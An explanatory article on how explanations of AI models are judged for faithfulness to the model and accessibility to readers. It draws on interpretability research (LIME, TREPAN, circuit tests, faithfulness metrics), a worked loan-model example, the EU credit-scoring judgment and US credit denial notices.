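# Faithfulness and accessibility as measures of explanations in AI interpretability

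## The two demands on an explanation of a model

In AI research, an explanation is any account of why a model behaves as it does. It may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a rule, a sentence, or a diagram of the model's internal parts. Researchers want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it is true of the model, and accessible, meaning that the people who need it can understand and use it.

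### Why a trained network needs explaining

A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary computer program. Most current AI models are instead neural networks, for which engineers choose an arrangement of simple connected calculations and a training procedure. The procedure then adjusts the numbers inside those calculations, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a body of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The resulting system works, but it contains no written reasons for what it does.

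Good test scores do not show what a system has learned. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), a doctoral thesis, recounts a well-known case from medicine. Neural networks were far better than traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would fare badly. But in the training data, patients with a history of asthma died of pneumonia less often than others, because hospitals knew asthma was dangerous and treated those patients faster and watched them more closely. A hospital that used a model trained on this data to decide who could wait might make the highest-risk patients wait longest.

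*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a similar fault in a program that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right on 94% of the test messages, but an explanation of one prediction showed that it was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. People would not have found this fault from the accuracy figure or by looking through the raw messages.

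### The forms an explanation can take

A list of important inputs scores each part of the input by how much, and in which direction, it pushed the output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a complex one so that people can read it instead. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, builds a surrogate for a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the complex model's output on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Other surrogates, such as decision trees, imitate the whole model.

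A sentence can describe a single unit inside a network, meaning a neuron or channel, as in "this neuron responds to the word *blue*". Many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often describe features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a pattern across many units, that researchers take to represent one concept. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once.

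A circuit is a set of connected network parts that researchers say carry out one behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) explains how three mid-sized language models add. According to the paper, the models represent numbers along a helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve, and add two numbers by manipulating their helices. This explanation is compact, but it explains almost nothing to readers who aren't comfortable with trigonometry.

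### The two properties

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does or how it computes it. An explanation can be right about the world without being faithful to the model. Camburu gives the example of a model that must judge whether "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "A person is in the park". A good argument for yes is that a woman is a person and that walking in the park means being there. This argument is sound, but it is a faithful explanation of the model's answer only if the model used it.

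Accessibility is how well the intended readers can understand an explanation and use it correctly. It is also called comprehensibility, intelligibility or understandability. It depends on the readers' background, purpose and available time. Ribeiro and colleagues expect machine learning practitioners to be able to understand a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, and expect laypeople to prefer a few weighted inputs. The kind of expertise also matters. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation clear to researchers who study network internals may be opaque to experts in the field where the model is used, and vice versa.

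### A loan model with three inputs

Suppose a model decides on loans from three yes/no facts about the applicant: a steady income (A), a missed payment in the past year (B) and a guarantor (C). It approves the loan if (A and not B) or C. The table shows the model's decision for each of the eight kinds of applicant, and the decisions that follow from two cruder explanations.

| Income (A) | Missed payment (B) | Guarantor (C) | Model | "Approves if C" | "Approves if A" |
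|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve | approve | refuse (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve | approve | refuse (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | approve | refuse (wrong) | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | refuse | approve (wrong) |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |

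The rule and the first four columns of the table are equally faithful to the model's behaviour, since both give the model's decision for every applicant. With three inputs, both are also easy to read. If the bank collected 30 yes/no facts about each applicant but the model still used only the same three, the rule would still be one line long. The table would have 1,073,741,824 rows, and reading it at one row per second without stopping would take 34 years. It would still be faithful, and a clerk could search it for one applicant's outcome, but it would be useless to anyone trying to understand how the bank decides.

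The two crude explanations differ in faithfulness but not in accessibility. "Approves if C" and "approves if A" are equally short and plain, but the first matches the model on seven of the eight rows and the second on only five. So either measure can drop while the other stays the same. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) calls the two concerns orthogonal because a score on one does not determine the score on the other.

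The count of seven out of eight measures faithfulness as if all kinds of applicant were equally common. Suppose that 60% of real applicants have a steady income, no missed payment and no guarantor, and that the rest fall evenly into the other seven kinds. "Approves if C" then agrees with the model for 40% of applicants and "approves if A" for about 83%, which reverses their ranking. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give the example of an animal recogniser, for which an explanation that ignores marsupials may be good enough in North America but not in Australia.

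The claim also has to be definite. Suppose a bank approves an applicant who has a steady income, no missed payments and a guarantor, and explains the approval by pointing to the guarantor. The explanation is right if the bank means that a guarantor was enough, but wrong if it means that the model would have refused the applicant without one, because the income and clean record would have been enough anyway. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that a bare list of important inputs leaves open which of these claims it makes, and that nobody can assess its accuracy until someone decides.

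The loan model could produce the same outputs by applying the rule or by looking up eight stored answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanism. If the model looks up its answers, the one-line rule is faithful only in the behavioural sense.

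### True but useless, readable but false

People usually want an explanation of a model because they have to decide whether to trust it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its own research, saying that seeing a model's mechanisms lets people check whether it deserves trust. Two extreme examples show how an explanation that is only faithful or only accessible can fail to help with that decision.

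The first is the full list of a network's operations. A neural network is a long chain of mathematical functions, so one could explain any output by writing out the whole chain as it applied to that input. Camburu notes that this would be of no use to a human. The asthma pattern would be spread over so much arithmetic that a doctor could not find it, and the doctor would still have to judge the model by its outputs. Milder cases appear in current research. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand, while a tiny one that researchers labelled by hand may be readable but incomplete.

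The other extreme is an invented story that reads well, which can appear without anyone intending to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe systems in which a separate component learns from explanations that people wrote, then writes its own explanation of the model's decision. The component learns what human explanations look like, but nothing in that training ties its text to the model's reasoning. Its explanations are therefore plausible, meaning that they seem convincing to a reader, whether or not they are true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be one in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

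An unfaithful explanation is arguably worse than an inaccessible one. A doctor given a page of arithmetic knows that she still doesn't understand the model. A judge given a readable but unfaithful explanation thinks he understands it and acts on that belief, and he couldn't detect the mistake from the explanation's wording. Camburu points out that an unfaithful explanation may lead people to trust a dangerous model or distrust a reliable one.

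Both failures came up in one European lawsuit. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the assessment worked. She could read the information she received, but it did not match the decision. According to the judgment, reproduced in the legal database BAILII, it showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". It added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives an example of an explanation that might meet it,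 which is telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

US lending law requires explanations to be faithful. Shanklin and colleagues explain that a lender who turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and that the official reading of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But these notices are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short and correct errors, and an accurate notice that applicants cannot understand would not do that.

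### What each property needs

A program could check "approves if C" against the loan model without any people, by running both on the eight cases and counting the matches. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human purposes do affect the earlier choice of which claim the explanation makes, but the test itself only compares the explanation with the model.

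Accessibility depends on the audience, so it can't be measured by comparing two objects alone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, describes understandability as depending on both the model and the human, and for that reason places the audience at the centre of the subject. The helix account of addition, for example, has one accessibility score for mathematicians and another for schoolchildren.

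The formula behind LIME shows what tends to happen as a result. To explain a model *f* near a case *x*, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how badly the explanation *g* imitates the model *f*, with π giving more weight to inputs close to *x*. The second term, Ω, is meant to keep the explanation readable, but it doesn't measure anything about the reader. For text, it limits the number of words in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues call Ω a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability". They suggest that the limit could depend on how much a user can handle, but they hold it constant and leave other values to future work.

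The word limit is a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure because it is easier to measure than the one they care about. A more direct method is to recruit readers and give them a task. A common task tests simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the model's output with the explanation, usually compared with how well they can predict it without. For the loan model, someone who always guesses "approve" is right on five of the eight rows, while someone who applies "approves if C" is right on seven, a gain of 25 percentage points. Studies with people are slow and expensive, and the results depend on who takes part, so some researchers replace the reader with an AI model or a formula that does the same task.

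Dasgupta and colleagues call the requirement that explanations make sense to people "hard to pin down" because it depends on the vagaries of human cognition, and they measure only faithfulness. A word count or a stand-in reader can produce a number without involving people, but it is an open question whether that number reflects what the intended readers would understand. Comparing the explanation with the model cannot answer that question.

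## Where the distinction came from and the names it has gone by

### From readable rules to copied networks

Researchers wanted learning programs to produce comprehensible results before they asked whether an explanation was true of a model. In a passage quoted in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Michalski's *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983) postulates that a program should produce "symbolic descriptions" similar to those a human expert might give after observing the same things. Michalski added that each part of a description should be a single "chunk" of information that a person can put directly into natural language.

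A program of this kind makes its decisions with the same rules it prints. If it had learned the loan rule, (A and not B) or C, that rule would be both the model and its description, so nobody would need to check whether the two matched. The check is necessary when the model is a neural network and people read a separate description instead of the model itself.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, a program that imitates a trained network with a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an answer). TREPAN first labels every training example with the network's answer. It then adds questions one at a time, each at the branch where agreement with the network could increase most. It finds that branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those cases on which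 the tree and the network disagree. Where a branch has too few training examples, TREPAN generates new ones and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases before choosing a question.

Craven and Shavlik judged the trees by accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of test cases the tree gets right, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong. On records of heart-disease patients, the trees were 81.8% accurate but agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four datasets.

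Because Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility "problematic to measure", they counted the questions in each decision tree and the symbols in those questions. A tree with fewer questions can have more symbols. On the heart data, the trees that TREPAN extracted from neural networks had an average of 11.8 questions and 20.8 symbols. The trees from C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data, averaged 17.5 of each. TREPAN's trees had more symbols because a single TREPAN question can test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold.

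A tree for the loan model could ask only whether the applicant has at least two of a steady income, a clean payment record and a guarantor. This tree matches the model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, with one question and three symbols. A tree that asks about the guarantor, then the income, then missed payments matches it on all eight, with three questions and three symbols. The first tree has fewer questions but the same number of symbols, and neither count shows which tree a loan clerk would follow more easily. Craven and Shavlik argued from their counts that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones, but they did not test the trees on readers.

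### The objective behind LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations help people trust and use machine learning if they are "faithful and intelligible". The LIME formula, L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), has a term for each requirement. L measures how far the explanation *g* departs from the model *f* near the input *x*, and Ω measures the complexity of *g*. LIME searches a family *G* of possible explanations, such as all decision trees or all weighted sums, for the *g* with the lowest total. Ω could be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum. For a classifier, *f*(*x*) is the probability that *x* belongs to a given class.

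For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues define the loss as:

L(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *z* is an altered copy of *x*, and *z*′ is the same copy in a form that people can read. For text, *z*′ records which of the original words remain, even if *f* works on a numerical encoding that nobody can read. LIME's loss is the weighted sum, over all the copies, of the squared difference between the model's output and the explanation's output. Each copy's weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

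LIME sets Ω to zero for any explanation with at most *K* non-zero weights and to infinity for any with more. *K* is therefore a hard limit, and LIME looks for the most faithful explanation within it.

Suppose a loan applicant has a steady income, a clean payment record and a guarantor. Removing any combination of these three facts gives eight versions of the applicant, including the original. If all eight have equal weight, the best weighted sums are:

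| Limit *K* | Income | Clean record | Guarantor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With a limit of two, the clean record would do as well as the income. Each increase in *K* lowers the loss but gives the reader another number to consider. The loss never reaches zero, because no weighted sum can reproduce "(A and not B) or C". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a weighted sum approximates the model poorly even near *x*, the family may contain no faithful explanation.

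Readability also affects the result before LIME computes anything, because someone has to choose the family *G* and the readable form *z*′. In an example from the LIME paper, a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. LIME's readable form for images records which patches of the picture are present, and no list of patches can explain a decision based on the overall tone.

### Persuasive and descriptive explanations

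Researchers who limited the complexity of their explanations often then evaluated them with people. Herman (2017) saw a danger in this in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman calls a method descriptive if it produces the most faithful explanation possible within a given format, such as decision trees less than ten levels deep, and persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations.

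People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches what they already expect. An explanation that agrees with a user's mistaken beliefs can therefore score better than a more faithful one. If high-scoring methods are the ones that get published, other researchers will copy them, and the field may unintentionally drift towards persuasive explanations.

Herman offered this as an argument, without an experiment, and proposed two remedies. The first is to work in two steps: fit a faithful tree, perhaps 40 levels deep, and then cut it to 10 levels for the reader. Anyone can then compare the two trees and see how much faithfulness the cut cost. The second is to add the user's expectations to the formula that the method minimises:

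*C* · Σ (*y*<sub>user</sub> − *y*<sub>expl</sub>)²

This term grows as the explanation's predictions move away from what the user expects. *C*, a number between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The term makes the size of the bias towards what users already believe an explicit choice, but doesn't remove that bias.

Herman's pair does not exactly match faithfulness and accessibility. Herman counts both limiting an explanation's length and fitting it to the user's beliefs as persuasive. But a shorter tree can be easier to follow without fitting the user's beliefs any better.

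Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, took up the warning in different terms. They judge an explanation by its interpretability, meaning that people can understand it, and its completeness, meaning that it describes the system's operation accurately. An explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They also consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. A word limit alone does not meet that standard, because someone who reads "approves if C" would also need to know that some applicants without a guarantor get loans.

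Jacovi and Goldberg mention readability as a separate quality, but their 2020 paper mainly distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems. Pinto and Paquette discuss explanations for teachers and students in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024). They call intelligibility and faithfulness "independent criteria" and argue that a useful explanation needs at least a minimum of each.

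Pinto and Paquette link the variety of terms to two research communities. Human-computer interaction researchers use the term "intelligibility" and usually have ordinary users in mind, while machine learning researchers use "explainability" or "interpretability" and tend to serve engineers. As a result, the two groups sometimes talk past each other. Pinto and Paquette also cite a review of explainable models of student performance that found no studies that had evaluated their explanations.

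### The two demands in official texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency, has published both demands as principles. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these four:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
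- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could satisfy it with a false or unreadable explanation. The second and third principles add such standards. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. For example, a bank might wrongly refuse a reliable customer but correctly explain how it reached that decision.

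Phillips and colleagues also point out that the two standards interact. A neuroscience professor might describe a new finding to a colleague in full technical detail, but give an undergraduate only the main points because the details would mean little to the student. They therefore want measures of explanation accuracy to allow for the level of detail the audience needs. They add that what people find meaningful changes as they gain experience with a system.

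These principles are voluntary, but people in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Austrian credit case, C-203/22, concerned the meaning of a phrase in the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union required the explanation to be both faithful to the procedure actually applied and accessible, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. The ruling also specifies the reader and the purpose, which researchers often leave open. The explanation must enable the person whom the decision concerns to understand and challenge it.

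Telling people how different data would have changed the result, as the court suggested, could meet both demands. Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant who has a steady income, a missed payment and no guarantor. The bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had not missed the payment, or if someone had guaranteed the loan. Both statements are true of the model, and she can understand them without seeing the rule.

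The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if a company objects that a proper answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court may therefore be able to check an explanation's faithfulness against material that the applicant never sees.

### The names for each property

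Jacovi and Goldberg observed in 2020 that the terms varied widely. As far as they know, the phrase "faithful interpretability" goes back to a 1985 work by Harrington and colleagues. They found other authors using "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy", "accountability", "transparency" and "robustness" for the same property or a similar one.

The distinction also appears in research on the internals of neural networks. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of work that describes units and features in words, warns that a description can be "accurate but incomprehensible". The table lists the main terms used in each work.

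| Work | Faithfulness | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| Michalski | no term | comprehensible |
| Craven and Shavlik | fidelity | comprehensibility |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | faithful, local fidelity | intelligible, interpretable |
| Herman | fidelity, descriptive | functional interpretability |
| Gilpin and colleagues | completeness | interpretability |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | accurate proxy | understandability, intelligibility, comprehensibility |
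| Jacovi and Goldberg | faithfulness | readability |
| Phillips and colleagues | explanation accuracy | meaningful |
| Pinto and Paquette | faithfulness | intelligibility |
| *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* | accuracy | readability and clarity |
| Barez and colleagues | attribution faithfulness | human interpretability, understandability |

"Accessibility" is one of several labels, and none of these works can be credited with coining it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* uses the word differently, for the goal of letting end users take part in improving a model. Phillips and colleagues come closer to the sense used here when they write that a detailed explanation may be less "useful and accessible" to some audiences. The EU judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, calls for an "easily accessible form", which could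 mean easy to obtain as well as easy to understand.

Some terms also change meaning between works. Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes the system. Barez and colleagues use it to mean the share of a behaviour that the identified parts of a network account for, and they measure it separately from faithfulness.

### One dimension among five

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating methods that explain the insides of networks:

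- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance that a method gives to each part of the network matches the effect of changing that part.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for.
- Stability: whether the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a different random starting point or a reworded input.
- Causal validity: whether the identified parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
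- Human interpretability: whether people can understand and use the explanation.

Researchers can assess the first four dimensions without readers. Barez and colleagues propose testing the fifth by having people predict a model's behaviour or repair its errors. They warn that such studies are slow, expensive and subjective. They consider no single dimension sufficient and want researchers to report all five, including unfavourable results.

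They also describe a "faithfulness–understandability gap", in which researchers often show that a method's output is understandable and informative but pay less attention to whether it is faithful to the model's mechanism. This imbalance rewards persuasive explanations, much as Herman feared nine years earlier.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* reports that evaluation with people is less common in research on network internals than in related language research, so the gap does not mean that researchers have tested understanding thoroughly. The survey suggests this is because describing what a unit with several meanings does is hard and costly, and because the field has traditionally written for experts debugging models. Both accounts could be right if researchers often include readable examples in their papers without testing them on readers.

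Barez and colleagues' detailed recommendations also rely partly on substitutes for human readers. Under human interpretability, they suggest checking whether people and AI models describe a feature consistently. For circuits, they list written descriptions and the trade-off between a circuit's sparsity and how much it explains. Sparsity measures size, as does the number of questions in one of TREPAN's trees.

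## Faithfulness and how it is tested

### Matching the outputs and matching the process

The loan rule, (A and not B) or C, where A is a steady income, B a missed payment and C a guarantor, is equivalent to (A or C) and (not B or C). Both versions always give the same decision, but they compute it in different steps. Suppose an explanation uses the first version, combining income and payment record into one intermediate value and approving the loan if either that value or C is true. Suppose the network actually uses the second version, computing two intermediate values, "income or guarantor" and "clean record or guarantor", and approving the loan only if both are true. The explanation is behaviourally faithful because its outputs always match the network's, but it describes steps that the network never takes.

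Changing a value inside the network can reveal this mismatch, which comparing outputs on ordinary applicants cannot. Suppose an applicant has no steady income, a missed payment and no guarantor, and is refused. If the explanation were right, there would be one intermediate value, and switching it from no to yes would get her approved. But the network has two intermediate values, both no for her, so she is still refused when either one is switched to yes, because the other is still no.

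*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines explanatory faithfulness, the mechanistic sense of the word, as how closely the values an explanation gives for each layer, or stage of calculation, match the network's own values over a stated range of inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, ask that an explanation give enough detail to rebuild each part of the network it covers, to within a chosen margin of error. This rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of a part of a network but doesn't give enough detail to rebuild it.

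Which sense of faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the bank's decision needs only an explanation that matches the model's outputs. An engineer who wants to know how the network will treat unfamiliar cases has more reason to care about the process, because two processes that agree on every case tested so far may differ on the next one.

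### Removing the inputs that an explanation names

DeYoung and colleagues devised two widely used tests for explanations that pick out important inputs, such as words in a text. Both measure how far the model's score for its original decision falls, compared with the full text, when part of the text is deleted. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the words the explanation picks out are deleted, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept.

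Comprehensiveness = score on full text − score without the named words

Sufficiency = score on full text − score on the named words alone

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite its name, a low sufficiency score. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a review is positive, and the explanation names the word "superb". If removing the word lowers the probability to 40%, comprehensiveness is 50 points. If keeping only that word lowers it to 85%, sufficiency is 5 points, and the explanation does well on both measures.

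Sun (2026) warns in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that deleting words can produce unusual inputs and remove useful context. A review cut down to one word, for example, is unlike the reviews the model learned from. The score may then fall because the text is unusual, regardless of what the deleted words contributed.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it predicts the effect of a change to the input within a set tolerance, and if the model's training included inputs changed in that way. They trained their language model, Steerling-8B, on text with some of the words masked, so removing a word produces a kind of input it was trained on. Only people who can train or retrain a model can use this approach.

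Dasgupta and colleagues avoid artificial inputs by checking an explanation against other real cases. If a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that the photograph contains a zebra, then other photographs with zebras should get the same label. They also use "sufficiency", but to mean the share of such cases that get the same label. In the loan model, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, "has a guarantor" has a sufficiency of 1 as an explanation for an approval, because the model approves all four kinds with a guarantor. "Has a steady income" has a sufficiency of 0.75, because the model approves three of the four kinds with a steady income.

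Their other measure, consistency, compares only cases that receive the same explanation. Suppose the bank gives "has a steady income" as its explanation only to applicants it has approved. Consistency is then 1, because they all got the same decision, while sufficiency is still 0.75. Both measures require explanations that cover more than one case, because if every applicant received a unique explanation, there would be nothing to compare.

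### Disabling the parts that an explanation names

A circuit makes a claim about the inside of the network, so researchers test it by interfering there. In activation patching, they run the network on an input, overwrite the outputs of chosen parts with reference values, and let the rest of the calculation carry on as usual. Barez and colleagues use this to define two scores for a set of parts *S* and a behaviour *B*:

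Necessity(*S*, *B*) = 1 − (average performance with *S* disabled) / (average performance of the full model)

Sufficiency(*S*, *B*) = (average performance with everything except *S* disabled) / (average performance of the full model)

Suppose the behaviour is naming capital cities, and performance is the model's score for the right city minus its score for a wrong one. The full model averages 10. The table gives invented results for two circuits and for a random set of parts of the same size.

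| Parts | Gap with these disabled | Gap with only these working | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit P | 8 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Circuit Q | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Random parts | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Circuit P can name capitals almost unaided, but removing it barely affects the model's performance because other parts can do the same job. The model cannot name capitals without circuit Q, although Q achieves little on its own. Which circuit a researcher preferred would therefore depend on whether they reported only sufficiency, which favors P, or only necessity, which favors Q. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random parts of the model. In this example, the comparison shows that removing P does barely more harm than removing random parts of the same size.

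A high necessity score can also mislead. If a model needs a part to produce any text, disabling that part would stop it from naming capitals, but the part would be a poor explanation of how the model names them correctly. Barez and colleagues therefore add a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

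Tests of necessity and sufficiency show that certain parts of a model matter, but not what they do. Interchange tests check what a part does by copying its value from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose that, according to an explanation, one part of the loan model records whether an applicant has a guarantor. A researcher can copy that part's value from an applicant who has one into a run for an applicant who doesn't. If the explanation is correct, the model should then approve the second applicant, and copying the value between two applicants who both have guarantors should change nothing.

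The results of all these tests depend on how researchers disable a part of the network. They may set its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on an altered input. Suppose a unit normally has a value of 5 and rises to 6 when the text mentions a country. Setting it to its average removes only the information about the country, while setting it to zero also removes a constant 5 that later parts of the network may rely on. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that circuit scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how parts are disabled. They concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits.

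On the usual scale, a circuit that performs exactly as well as the full model scores 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 3.48. This can happen when the parts outside a circuit normally work against the behaviour, so that removing them exaggerates it. A circuit that outperforms the full model also fails to match it. The paper reports another circuit, in the language model Gemma-2-2b, that scored only 0.07, and suggests that this circuit left out many of the features involved.

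### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show how much the tests' results can differ, using a made-up model with four inputs. The model's score is 20 when all four are present, and removing each input on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each give every input an importance number. The removal tests use the two inputs that each explanation ranks highest. A third test, infidelity, averages the squared differences between each input's importance number and the fall in the score when only that input is removed.

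| Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each test ranks a different explanation first. The explanation in the top row gives exactly the right fall in the score for removing each single input, so its infidelity is zero. But its sufficiency is very poor, because inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. Most of input 1's effect depends on other inputs being present. The bottom explanation has the best comprehensiveness, because removing inputs 3 and 4 leaves only inputs 1 and 2, which produce that same low score.

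Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices, and rewrite eight existing tests as combinations of them. The first is whether the explanation claims that the decision needed certain inputs, that those inputs were enough for it, or that removing each one would change the score by a stated amount. The second is which comparisons to use to test that claim, including what replaces a missing input and whether inputs are removed singly or in groups. The third is how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or by measuring how closely predicted changes correlate with actual ones.

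They argue that the tests disagree because each one computes a different quantity exactly, so more precise measurement would not make them agree. Their analysis covers only explanations that score or select inputs, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023) takes a similar position on explanations of a network's internals. It treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and holds that the right measure depends on the situation. For example, a safety case might require a perfect match on some kinds of input but allow errors on others.

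Sun found that faithfulness tests for chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, disagree in trained models as well. Some tests alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Another makes the model unlearn the information in one step, then checks the answer. When Sun trained models to do better on one test at a time, the gains did not reliably carry over to the others, so a developer who improves one faithfulness score may have improved little else.

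### The case of credit denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail a method that Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the principal reasons in a US credit denial notice. The method starts from a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It switches the reference applicant's details to the refused applicant's one at a time and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk. Each rise can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all possible orders. The notice then names the factors with the highest averages.

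The result depends on the choice of reference. Nair and colleagues use a strong applicant as the reference in their illustration, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using one who only just qualifies, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short. The official reading of the rule gives this some support, since one of its two example methods compares the refused applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

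How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Whichever member of the pair switches last gets the full 4, and each is last in half of the orders, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either member of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

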